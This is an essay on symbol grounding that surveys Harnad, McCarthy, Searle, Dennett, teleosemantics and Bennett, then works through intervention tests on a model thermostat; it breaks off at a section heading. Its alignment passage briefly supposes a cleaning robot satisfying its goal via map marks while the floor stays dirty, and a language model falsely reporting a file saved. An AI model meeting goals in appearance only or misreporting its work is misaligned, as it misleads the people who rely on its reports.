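# Grounding through perception and action loops: testing whether a thermostat, a cleaning robot or a language model has states about the world

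## Internal states, things in the world, and the loop between them

Grounding, in the philosophy of mind and in artificial intelligence, is the connection between a state inside a system and the thing in the world that the state is about. The idea applies even to simple machines. A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and people take the bend to stand for the temperature of the room. A cleaning robot finishes its pass over the kitchen floor and marks the kitchen as done on its map. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how text tends to continue, writes "the file is saved".

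Each machine has an internal state, which is a physical or computational variable that has taken one value when it could have taken another. In the thermostat it is the bend of a metal strip, in the robot a mark on a map, and in the language model a pattern of activity in a neural network. The thing a state is supposed to be about is its referent. In these examples, the referents are the warmth of the room, the kitchen floor and a file on the disk. We can easily read each state as being about its referent, but a householder can also decide that a coin lying heads up on a shelf means the kitchen is clean, even though the coin has nothing to do with the kitchen. What makes the machines' states any different from the coin?

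A state is grounded if its connection to what it refers to does not depend on an outside interpreter. Philosophers disagree about what kind of connection is enough. Some require a reliable correlation, while others require a history of selection or design.

### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings, never to a horse or a cup of tea. A learner who already speaks another language has some hope. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in much this way, but only because they could draw on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for a learner with no first language, even one given the whole of Chinese literature, computer programs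 included.

The dictionary is an analogy for a theory that had prevailed in cognitive science for several decades, which held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rule. A symbol system in Harnad's strict sense contains tokens of arbitrary shape and explicit rules for combining them based only on their shape. An outsider can give the whole system a consistent meaning, but that meaning doesn't affect how the system runs. A program that sorts records goes through the same steps whether the records stand for horses or unpaid bills. The symbol grounding problem is how the meaning of the symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of being supplied by the people who read its output.

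Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, restate the puzzle for language models, which compute with long lists of numbers instead of discrete symbols. Statistical patterns in text shape these numbers, so they are less arbitrary than a programmer's labels. On the face of it, though, they relate only to other numbers, and the learner is still going round in the dictionary. (Coelho Mollo and Millière go on to argue that some models get out all the same.)

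A standard answer in 1990 was that symbols acquire meaning once the system has the right connection to the world. Harnad replied that finding the right connection is very nearly the whole problem, because the hard part is picking out what the symbols refer to. His proposal starts from the senses. A learner sees many horses and non-horses, gets feedback on which is which, and so acquires a detector for the features that set horses apart. The name "horse" attaches to that detector, and "stripes" to another. The learner can then acquire "zebra" from description alone, as a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra at first sight.

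Harnad did not think a sensor is enough for meaning, since the image in a camera does not mean the scene in front of it. On his account, meaning also requires names that combine into statements, and a system that can discriminate, identify and describe the things those names refer to. A thermostat falls far short of this. It can be described as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but nothing inside it spells out that rule, and it has no symbols in his sense. It has no language but is in constant contact with the air around it, unlike a dictionary, which has plenty of symbols but no contact with the world. Whether a thermostat's states are grounded is therefore a somewhat different question from Harnad's, because it concerns internal states in general and not only words.

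### How a feedback loop works

Harnad's proposal runs mostly in one direction, from things through the senses to names, and he deliberately left motor skills aside. A thermostat also acts. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a simple thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is one degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is one degree above, and leaves it unchanged in between.

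Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 °C and somebody opens a window. The air cools, and so does the metal strip that serves as the sensor. The mechanism compares the strip's position with the set point, the target value for what a controller senses. At 19 °C the strip closes an electrical contact, and the system acts by lighting the furnace. The radiators warm the air, the air warms the strip, and at 21 °C the contact opens and the furnace goes out. This is a feedback loop, because what the sensor detects affects the system's action, which changes what the sensor detects next. The open window is a disturbance, an outside influence that would have changed the room's temperature if the system had done nothing. Engineers call the quantity that a loop actually holds steady against disturbances its controlled variable.

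In a thermostat, the position of the strip both depends on the room's temperature and affects it, without anyone having to read it. A thermometer on the same wall may contain the same kind of strip, but its bending changes nothing in the room unless a person looks at it and acts. A furnace on a timer heats the room but senses nothing. Someone designed the thermostat and someone set its dial, but the loop keeps running without them. This makes the loop an obvious place to look for a connection between internal states and the world that does not depend on an interpreter.

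### McCarthy's three beliefs and Searle's reply

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", claimed that a thermostat has beliefs, partly, as he admitted, to provoke. He ascribed three to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, the thermostat has no beliefs about anything else, including whether the heat is on.

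McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but only modestly useful, since anybody can understand the mechanism without doing so. It is a little more useful for thinking about thermostats as a class, because models measure temperature in different ways but the same three beliefs apply to all of them.

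The philosopher John Searle thought this absurd. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he asked readers to consider what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which have a definite content and can be strong or weak, anxious or secure. He wrote that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because tools extend human purposes, but the purposes belong to the humans. He argued that if the thermostat did have beliefs, so would most of the other machines in the room, and scientists studying the mind could no longer explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. In a later passage, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, Searle recalls asking McCarthy in person what his thermostat believed, and getting the three beliefs for an answer.

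Searle said he was asserting his view of thermostats without argument, but the same paper contains an argument that threatens any attempt to explain meaning by a loop of perception and action. Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out in response to those that come in. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Researchers at Yale had objected that a computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs would be different. Searle therefore imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the characters come from the camera and some of those he hands out drive the motors, though he doesn't know this. He still understands nothing, and he concludes that the robot moves because of its wiring and program and has no mental states. On this view, a device can sense, act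 and regulate well without its states meaning anything to it.

Searle's story is persuasive about understanding but less conclusive about grounding. If a cup appears in front of the robot's camera, the man receives a different character, and if he hands out a different character, the arm moves differently. This is true whether or not he knows it and whether or not anyone outside is watching. Searle would say that this is only causation, and that any meaning computers appear to have is in the minds of their programmers and users. But he conceded that the robot reply adds causal relations with the outside world. A theory of grounding has to specify which of those relations matter.

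McCarthy denied having said that all machinery has beliefs. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) restricted beliefs to systems that somebody can best describe by ascribing beliefs to them. He gave the example of telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a draft of a popular essay, McCarthy (1983) explained that he had chosen the thermostat because one can understand it without the concept of belief. It is a limiting case, like the number one in arithmetic, with a stone corresponding to zero.

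This reply answers the charge of seeing minds everywhere, but it relies heavily on usefulness, which depends partly on who is doing the describing. McCarthy also drew an argument from code-breaking. A fairly long coded message almost never has two sensible solutions, so a solution that works is very probably the right one. In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy (1986) applied this to machines, arguing that a reasonably elaborate robot will admit only one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals, and that the ambiguous machines philosophers like to cite are rare.

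That is a good reason to think that readers can't simply choose how to interpret a complicated machine, but it has two weaknesses as an account of grounding. First, McCarthy's 1979 paper makes an exception for very short messages, and a thermostat with three states counts as one. "Too hot" might be about the room, the air beside the wall or the strip itself, and the thermostat's ordinary behaviour doesn't decide between them unless something like the candle makes their temperatures differ. Second, a unique interpretation need not be the system's own. Harnad's Chinese dictionary may well have only one sensible interpretation too, but it has that interpretation because the people who wrote it spoke Chinese.

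### What a grounded state can lack

Much of the disagreement between McCarthy and Searle comes from the word "belief", which implies much more than a connection to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's states can be grounded, but they explicitly do not claim that the model understands language or knows what its words mean. In their view, grounded states may be a step towards understanding, knowledge and agency, but are unlikely to be enough for any of them.

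McCarthy drew a similar line while still ascribing beliefs to the thermostat. He wrote that it believes the room is too cold, but that there is no need to say it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of that sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. He also denied that it believes it has beliefs. On consciousness, Harnad allowed that even a machine with the full range of human abilities, and with symbols grounded as well as possible, might still lack subjective meaning.

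Having a goal is also different from having a grounded state. The wall thermometer has no set point and no goal, yet on some theories its strip is about the temperature as much as the thermostat's is. A grounded state can be false. A candle under the thermostat makes it shut off the furnace in a cold room, which is a mistake only if the thermostat's state was about the room.

### Why the connection matters for AI alignment

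Grounding matters to AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, whether or not machines have minds. People state goals in terms of things in the world, such as a clean floor, but a machine acts on its internal states. If the state that guides a cleaning robot tracks the marks on its own map instead of the dirt, the robot can fully meet its goal and still leave the floor dirty. Similarly, a language model can report that a file is saved when it isn't, so anyone who relies on the report is relying on a connection between it and what is on the disk.

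Harnad thought that AI as engineering could often do without intrinsic meaning. The entries in an automated dictionary, for example, don't need to mean anything to the dictionary. That seems right, because the person who consults it connects the entries to the world. This reasoning is less reassuring for a machine that acts for hours while nobody reads its output.

McCarthy's own heating system shows how such a connection fails. His house had become too hot upstairs, and he wondered which thermostat had the wrong belief. Neither did. A controller had signalled for the hot water to stop, but the valve was stuck. McCarthy saw no reason to credit the system with knowing that it could not stop the flow, since nothing in it registered whether the command had worked. He wrote that a more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded and would report failures. If the controller could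 have printed "the water is off", it would have done so because it had sent the command, whether or not the water had stopped. A language model can likewise write "the file is saved" based only on having sent the command to save it.

Normal operation hides such failures because the valve usually closes when the controller signals it to, so a state that follows the command also matches what the water is doing. Testers have to intervene to find out which of the two the state follows. They can change the internal state while leaving the world as it is, and see whether the system acts as it would if the referent had changed. They can then change the referent, and separately the things that usually change with it, and see whether the state and the system's actions still follow the referent.

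## Choosing the standard a grounded state must meet

A tester has to choose a standard for grounding before starting, because the main candidates give different results even for something as simple as a thermostat. Suppose the tester carries out both interventions and finds that the thermostat's strip follows the temperature of the room nine times out of ten. That is enough if a grounded state only has to correlate with its referent. It is much weaker evidence if the state also needs a function, and no evidence if the system has to be able to use words.

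### Correlation

The least demanding standard requires only that the internal state and its referent vary together. For example, a thermostat's electrical contact should close when the room is cold. Under Shea's definition in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the closed contact carries correlational information about the cold if P(cold | closed) ≠ P(cold), that is, if learning that the contact is closed changes the probability that the room is cold.

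Mutual information turns this yes-or-no condition into a quantity. For two variables X and Y,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values. Here p(x,y) is how often the pair occurs, and p(x)p(y) is how often it would occur if the variables were independent. The unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

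Suppose the room is cold half the time, and the contact matches it nine times in ten:

| | Contact closed | Contact open |
|---|---|---|
| Room cold | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Room warm | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the contact and the room were unrelated, every cell would hold 0.25. Each matching cell contributes 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.38 bits, and each mismatching cell contributes 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −0.12. The total is 0.53 bits. Before looking at the contact, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the room is cold, so looking removes just over half of it. The total would be zero for a coin that lies heads up whatever happens in the kitchen.

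This standard is attractive because it requires no interpretation. A tester can count how often states occur together without knowing how, or whether, the device encodes temperature. Shea notes that neuroscientists have long worked in a similar way, looking for neurons whose firing rate correlates with a stimulus such as an edge in one part of the visual field.

Some correlations hold only by luck. Shea imagines a shade of green that on meat is a sign of a harmful bacterium. Somebody who falls ill from the meat may then avoid leaves of the same shade, which happen to be poisonous for an unrelated reason. They would be right about the leaves, but only by accident. Shea therefore counts a correlation as exploitable only within a region where it holds for a single underlying reason. In a thermostat, the reason is that the strip's two metals expand at different rates, and the region covers the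 ordinary conditions in which the room's air, rather than a nearby candle, warms the strip.

Even with that restriction, far too many states meet the standard. The plaster on the wall expands slightly as the room warms, so it also carries information about the temperature. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the room carries the same 0.53 bits about the contact as the contact carries about the room. In the AI alignment essay *Teleosemantics!*, Abram Demski (2023) asks why, in that case, a map is about the territory and the territory isn't about the map. Causation doesn't settle the direction in a feedback loop, because warmth bends the strip and the strip's position also affects the warmth.

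The more serious problem is that correlation doesn't define what counts as an error. In one case in twenty, the room is cold and the contact is open. The table shows only that this combination is rare, though we would naturally call it a mistake. A contact wired backwards, so that it closed in warm rooms nine times in ten, would have the same mutual information.

A defender can reply that we should choose the matching between device and world that is right most often, and count the remaining mismatches as errors. Demski doubts that this works in general. A blindfolded person who is in Paris but believes she is in London may have a detailed mental map of her surroundings that is entirely wrong. Perhaps her years of accurate beliefs about other places are enough to fix what her present beliefs are about, but he sees no guarantee that accurate beliefs will always outweigh mistaken ones. The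 method also makes the meaning of each part of a map depend on every other part.

The thermostat, the wall thermometer and the plaster all meet this standard, but a tester who only watches could miss the correlation. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the room is cold, and that uncertainty is very low in a well-regulated room, which is almost never cold. The better the thermostat works, the less correlation an observer will find, unless somebody heats and cools the room on purpose.

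### Specific fit between device and world

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) proposed that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. This works for people, clams and, to a modest extent, thermostats, but not for a lectern. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this wouldn't improve our predictions, because we already knew that it would stay put.

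A rule for when to ascribe beliefs does not settle what a thermostat's beliefs are about. Dennett first grants the thermostat half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then removes most of their content, because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can say only that it can "believe" some quantity A is too F or too G, and do K when it "wants" more F. Nothing in the control mechanism ties it to warmth, since with different inputs and outputs it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

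An engineer could give the thermostat vision to pick out people huddled and shivering, hearing so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. She could also have it choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the mechanism could do. Dennett argues that eventually we can't imagine it working in any other setting, and that we then say it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

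By this standard, a state is grounded to the degree that the system could not go on working if something else replaced the state's referent. Dennett describes the constraint between a system and its environment as running both ways. A rich system held in one state suits only a very particular environment. If we leave its state free and put it somewhere new, its senses will register the change and drive it into a state that suits the new place.

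The best argument for the standard is that it shows how content could develop from mechanism in small steps. Dennett writes that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world. A thermostat has a minimally demanding representation, a household robot would have a more demanding one, and a person differs from both in degree, though enormously. He also cites McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, where a longer message has fewer plausible decodings. Extra senses and actions lengthen the message.

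An obvious objection is that this standard makes belief depend on the observer. An engineer who understands a thermostat's wiring has no need to treat it as an agent. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to us. They predict what happens on Wall Street particle by particle, without attributing beliefs to anyone. If belief depends on the observer, we might not be believers from their point of view.

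Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they saw that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. We can choose whether to adopt the strategy, but how well it works when we do is an objective matter.

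This is a good reply about stockbrokers, but it helps the thermostat less, because a thermostat has little pattern for a Martian to miss. Even in rich systems, specificity can't determine which individual object a state is about. Nothing in the inner organisation of a person, or of the most elaborate thermostat, distinguishes the boiler in the cellar from an exact duplicate somewhere else. Dennett says the thermostat's state is about the boiler it "is fastened to", and that the same kind of fact is needed to complete the reference of human beliefs. So specificity narrows down the kind of thing a state could be about, and the system's actual connections to the world determine which individual it is about.

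A bare thermostat scores just above zero on this standard. A tester who wants a yes-or-no answer will have to choose a cutoff, and Dennett gives no reason to prefer one cutoff over another.

### Function

A third approach, teleosemantics, starts from the possibility of error. Its theories hold that what a state is about depends on its function, usually meaning what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and so caused hearts to spread. Pumping is therefore the function, and a heart that can't pump still has it. In the same way, a state can have the function of matching something in the world and fail to match it, an error that correlation could not allow for.

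Theories in this family differ over which function matters. Fred Dretske began with a strict kind of correlation that he called indication. A state indicates a condition if, in the right background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, but it would stop doing so if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started ringing them. Nothing can indicate falsely, but a state can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating. For Dretske, a state represents what it was recruited to indicate.

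Ruth Millikan looked instead at whatever uses the state. When a beaver splashes its tail, the beavers nearby dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving at a splash benefited earlier beavers only when there was danger. The signal only had to be right often enough to be worth acting on.

Different standards can give different verdicts on the same case. A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. On Millikan's account, the state that triggers the tongue is about food, because snapping helped ancestral frogs survive only when it caught food. Karen Neander replies that the frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement and has never been sensitive to nutrition, so natural selection cannot have favored it for responding to nutrition. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet rolling past has made a mistake on Millikan's account but not on Neander's.

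Shea works out his own version using a machine similar to a thermostat. It moves along a line until it reaches a point T, and returns if pushed away. One internal register, r, correlates with its position. The machine subtracts r from a stored value, t, and uses the difference to set the speed of its wheels, so it stops when the difference reaches zero. Suppose there is a charger at T, and the machine would stop running if it never got there. Reaching T is then what Shea calls a task function, because the machine reaches T robustly, from many starting points and despite interference, and because reaching T in the past has helped keep it running. If noise disturbs r and the machine stops short, we can explain the failure by saying that r misrepresented the machine's position.

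On Demski's account, a symbol means what somebody or something has optimised it to reflect accurately. This gives meaning a direction, which mutual information lacks. We could improve the fit between a map and a territory by changing either one, but the mapmaker changes the map. A thermostat contains both kinds of fit. Its maker chose and calibrated the strip so that its position would follow the room's temperature, which for Demski makes the strip a kind of map. The dial works the other way, since the furnace changes the room's temperature to match the setting.

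#### Swampman

The best-known objection to teleosemantics comes from a story by the philosopher Donald Davidson. By a freak accident, particles in a swamp come together to form an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, walks, talks and jokes as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so his parts have no functions. On a teleological theory, he therefore has no thoughts about anything, which many people find very hard to believe.

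One defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Millikan and Neander among others, compares meaning with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up would not be water, even if we were sure it was. If having the right history is part of what meaning is, then Swampman's apparent thoughts are like that liquid, and our intuitions about him prove little.

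Shea gives a reason to think that history matters. In his example, an earthquake in an engineer's workshop happens to shake together a copy of the charging machine. A random jolt then changes t, so the copy heads for a different point. At that moment, nothing determines whether it has failed to reach T or succeeded in reaching a new target. Once the copy has moved about for a while and recharged at T, there is an answer. Shea accepts that such a system has no content when it first appears, but holds that it will acquire some very soon. He limits the claim to simple systems and unconscious processes, leaving open whether a swamp human might have conscious thoughts from the beginning.

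Demski took up the problem in a later essay, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, after a reader objected that nothing had ever optimised Swampman's thoughts. He calls something historically optimised if an optimiser shaped it, and structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by supposing that they serve a purpose, whatever their origin. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense. If that sense is enough for meaning, then we would also have to say that "1+1=2" means something when drifting gas atoms spell it out by chance, as they eventually will somewhere in the universe. Requiring a history of optimisation rules out both the gas and Swampman.

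Demski regards this as a choice more than a refutation, and admits that his discussion is too loose for firm conclusions. If he had to require a history, he would accept that Swampman's first thoughts are about nothing, because such a miracle hardly matters for AI safety. He adds that Swampman's brain would immediately begin correcting his thoughts against what he sees, which would give them a history. That seems enough for testing real machines, since thermostats and robots all have a past. The practical difficulty is finding out what that past was.

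#### Whose function is it?

A thermostat's history is mostly the history of its design. If its bimetallic strip represents the temperature only because an engineer intended it to, does that function belong to the thermostat or to the engineer?

Shea includes deliberate design among the sources of task functions, alongside natural selection, learning and contribution to survival. He then sets it aside because a designer's intentions depend on thoughts that already have meaning, so they can't explain where meaning comes from. His charging machine avoids this problem because it has to reach the charger to keep running. Keeping a house warm does nothing similar for a thermostat, which runs just as well in a freezing house until somebody replaces it.

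Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, discusses an example of Dennett's that shows how much can depend on other people's purposes. A vending machine built for American quarters also accepts a Panamanian coin. Accepting that coin is a mistake in the United States, but once somebody moves the machine to a bar in Panama, accepting a quarter is the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and Dennett attributes the difference to a change in what its owners want.

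Demski thinks the distinction between original and borrowed purpose is "somewhat chasing a ghost". A training algorithm optimises a language model, people designed the algorithm, and evolution shaped the people. If having something purposeful further back in the chain disqualified a state, it is hard to see why human states would still qualify.

The definition of grounding gives a partial answer, since it rules out only dependence on an outside interpreter, and a designer isn't an interpreter. But when a candle shuts the furnace off, this is a mistake rather than just an event because of what the engineer intended. The thermostat therefore has a function, but one that comes from its designer, and a tester should record that separately.

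Even if we count the designer's purpose, versions of teleosemantics disagree about whether a thermostat has states about the world. On Demski's account an ordinary thermostat does, since somebody picked its strip because it follows the temperature. Shea excludes systems that respond to a single cue. A flower that closes at dusk only because the air cools doesn't represent the evening, but one that responds to both warmth and light may. He also considers a thermostat with two sensors, one for sunlight and one for thermal expansion, which controls both a radiator valve and an air vent. He concludes that its states have content, though mentioning that content adds little to a plain causal explanation. By that reasoning, a thermostat with one strip falls just short of having content.

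### Full sensorimotor capacity

Harnad's standard for grounding concerns words, so adding a second sensor would not meet it. He has restated the standard in two recent exchanges with chatbots. The longer one, with OpenAI's GPT-4, appears in Harnad, *Language writ large* (2025), where he separates two versions of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A system passes T2 if nobody can tell its use of language from a person's. To pass T3, it must also match a person in what it can do in the physical world, and its words must be connected to those abilities. For Harnad, grounding is the T3 capacity to detect and interact with the things that words refer to.

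Harnad still relies on the Chinese dictionary argument that definitions help only a learner who already has some categories from dealing with things directly. A language model can give a good definition to a person who has such categories, but for the model itself, Harnad says, the definition hangs from "verbal skyhooks". He adds that the model lacks grounding completely, not just partly, because indirect grounding must build on direct grounding, which the model doesn't have.

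Harnad also thinks that Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't work against T3. Searle could carry out a text-only program himself, because a program is the same program whatever runs it. But seeing a cup and picking it up are physical processes, so Searle could follow the robot's rulebook without doing either.

The standard is all or nothing, which makes it hard to apply to partial cases, such as a language model joined to a robot that can handle a few hundred kinds of object. When the chatbot DeepSeek suggested such a hybrid in the exchange Harnad published as *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), he called "hybrid" a weasel word. His criterion is total indistinguishability from a person for an open-ended period, not for ten minutes in a contest. He regarded anything less as a fragment, like a program that plays chess. He allowed that there might be a "toddler" version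 of T3 equipped with a dictionary, but the toddler's own dealings with the world would have to come first.

That reply is consistent for someone who wants to explain the whole of human cognition, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular robot's word "cup" has anything to do with cups. A dog would fail T3, yet it would be odd to conclude that nothing in a dog's brain is about its food. It seems reasonable to apply Harnad's criterion one word at a time, asking whether the system can find the things a word names and deal with them appropriately, though Harnad would not call passing this narrower test grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on function instead, and reach a different verdict from Harnad's on some language models.

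A thermostat, which has no words, fails outright.

### Unity of explanation

Bennett agreed with most of what Dennett said about belief, but thought that Dennett counted too many things as having beliefs. A chemical explanation of an animal's behaviour would be deeper and more precise than one based on its wants and thoughts, so Bennett looked for a reason to ever use the second kind. He proposed the unity condition, which says that talk of wants and thoughts is legitimate only when it unifies behaviour that chemistry would leave unconnected. In his view, not knowing the chemistry excuses such talk but doesn't justify it. He also rejected the reply that we are free to describe things however we like, because he thought this attitude allowed even thermostats to count as having beliefs.

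He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This gets it food. But one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover every case, so it adds nothing to say that the creature wants food and thinks it can get some. A different animal might respond to various smells and sounds by running, swimming, climbing or killing. The only good way to describe what those situations share is that in each one the animal could do something to get food, and its movements share only a tendency to get it. Here we can't describe the pattern without mentioning food, and this justifies saying that the animal's states are about food.

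Real animals make mistakes, so the description has to allow for them. Bennett takes the situations in which food is available and which resemble the present one to the animal's senses, and calls these the comparison set. The animal does what would probably bring it food if the present situation belonged to that set. The situation usually does belong, but when it doesn't, the animal has made a mistake, and we can say so without knowing how the animal evolved.

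Bennett defends this against Dennett, who thought that we need evolution to make sense of error. Suppose an animal usually catches flies but sometimes snaps up a windblown bit of bark. It may be mistaking the bark for a fly, or it may just be after small dark things. Bennett suggests looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways, and ignores every other chance to eat bark, then it is after flies, and the bark was an error.

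Bennett objects to his own earlier work that a pattern in past behaviour might be a coincidence. We have seen an animal run, swim and climb for food, and now it would have to dig. Unless we have some reason to expect that it will, "it wants food" only sums up what has already happened and explains nothing. He answers that either evolution or learning can supply the reason. If the animal's ancestors survived because they had mechanisms for getting food, it is no accident that the animal has so many of them. If it can learn which actions lead to food, we can expect it to use methods that we haven't yet seen. Bennett therefore brings history back in, but gives it a different role from the one it has in teleosemantics. He uses it to explain why we can rely on the pattern, and uses the pattern itself to determine what the animal's states are about.

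The thermostat has what Bennett calls the skeleton of the thing, since it does something that brings about a particular result. The vending machine lacks even that, because nothing it does gets coins into it. But a single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does. When the strip cools, the contact closes and the furnace lights. Unity comes in degrees, and Bennett thinks thermostats have too little of it to qualify. The reason is not that they are artefacts. Dennett's enriched thermostat, which watches for shivering people and shops for fuel, might well qualify, because only the warmth of the room would unite its varied activities.

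### What a tester would have to measure

Some of these standards are much easier to apply than others. For correlation, fit and unity, a tester can experiment on the device as it stands. For function, the tester also needs records of how the system was built or trained, because two devices can match in every part but have different histories. Harnad's standard requires an open-ended comparison with a human being.

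| Standard | What the tester measures | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How often each internal state occurs with each state of the referent, while somebody varies the referent | Mutual information above zero, for one stable reason |
| Specific fit | How many other jobs or surroundings the same mechanism would work in | Very few, with no agreed cut-off |
| Function | What selection, learning, survival or design put the state there to track, and whether it can fail to track it | A history in which tracking the referent explains why the state is there |
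| Full sensorimotor capacity | Whether the system can recognise and handle the things its words name | No detectable difference from a person, with no time limit |
| Unity of explanation | How many different inputs and actions lead to the same result, and whether one simple mechanism covers them all | The cases have nothing in common except the result |

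## The test step by step, worked on a thermostat

Let X be the internal state, R its proposed referent and A the system's action. In a thermostat, X is the temperature reading that the strip provides, R is the temperature of the room, and A is the fraction of the time that the heater runs. A tester can look for the right connections between them in five steps:

1. Change R and see whether X follows.
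2. Set X from outside, leaving R alone, and see whether A changes.
3. Check that the new A is what would serve the system's goal if R really had the value that X now shows.
4. Release X and see whether sensing brings it back to R.
5. Change the world while X lags behind, and see whether the system performs worse as a result.

No single author has set out the whole procedure. The first two steps use ordinary tools of causal inference. William Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989) describes a test that covers much of the first four steps by disturbing the whole loop at once. The last step comes from Alex Flint's essay series *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021).

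The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that makes the first two steps precise. Step 1 uses P(X | do(R)), the probability of each reading X when somebody sets the room to temperature R. A system passes if these probabilities change with R. Step 2 uses P(A | do(X)), the probability of each heater setting A when somebody sets the reading to X. A system passes if these probabilities change with X. The "do" matters because a thermostat's reading affects the room's temperature as well as the other way round. A tester who only watches gets P(X | R), which mixes the two effects.

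### A model room

Suppose that the temperature of a room depends only on the weather and the heater:

room temperature = outside temperature + 30 × fraction of the time the heater runs

The set point is 20 °C and it is 5 °C outside, so the heater has to run 50% of the time to keep the room 15 °C warmer than outside. The controller stores this fraction and keeps adjusting it. It raises the fraction by 10 percentage points an hour for each degree the reading is below 20 °C, and lowers it at the same rate for each degree above. In the model, the air responds to the heater at once. Real rooms respond more slowly but would settle at the same temperatures.

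If the outside temperature suddenly falls to −1 °C, the room drops to 14 °C and the reading drops with it. The controller increases the fraction of time the heater runs, and the room recovers to 17.8 °C after twenty minutes and 19.7 °C after an hour. The room settles at 20 °C with the heater running 70% of the time, which keeps it 21 °C warmer than the outside. An identical room whose heater is stuck at 50% stays at 14 °C.

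That brief dip is little use for step 1, because the thermostat soon undoes the change in R that the tester wanted to study. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, explains why it is hard to set a quantity that something is already controlling. Either the tester overpowers the controller, which puts it into a state it rarely reaches in normal use, or she fails to set the quantity and only adds another disturbance. With a thermostat, she can avoid this by disconnecting the heater from the controller and using a portable heater to hold the room at 17, then 20, then 23 °C. If the readings are 17, 20 and 23, X follows R.

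Leaving everything connected and watching for a few months would not reveal what the thermostat senses. Kennaway simulated a controller whose equations are the same as the model room's apart from the constants, with a fixed set point and a disturbance that varied at random. The correlation between the controller's output and the disturbance was −0.999. Between the output and the quantity the controller sensed, it was 0.002, and he judged anything below about 0.05 indistinguishable from zero. In the model room, the heater's running time would therefore follow the weather almost perfectly and show no relation to the room's temperature, even though that temperature is the only thing the thermostat senses.

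More data would not help, because successful control causes the lack of correlation. The tester would also find it hard to work out the room's temperature from the heater and the weather. In another simulation, Kennaway supposed that a researcher could measure only the part of the disturbance that accounted for 90% of the total variation. The sum of this part and the controller's output had a correlation of only 0.13 with the controlled quantity, though it would have matched exactly if the whole disturbance had been included.

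The same thing happens with people. *Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) describes a task in which a person uses a mouse to hold a cursor on a target while a computer keeps pushing the cursor away. One participant kept the cursor within about 1% of its possible range. The cursor's position was the only information this person had to act on, yet it accounted for only 5% of the variation in the mouse's movements, or 12% after the best adjustment for reaction time.

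Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, point out a related trap, which they call the behavioral illusion. When it gets 6 degrees colder outside, the heater runs for an extra 20% of the time, because 6/30 = 0.2. The 30 depends on the heater and the walls, so any thermostat that holds the room at 20 °C would give the same figure, whatever its mechanism. The illusion is to mistake that figure for a fact about how the thermostat responds to cold weather.

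### The test for the controlled variable

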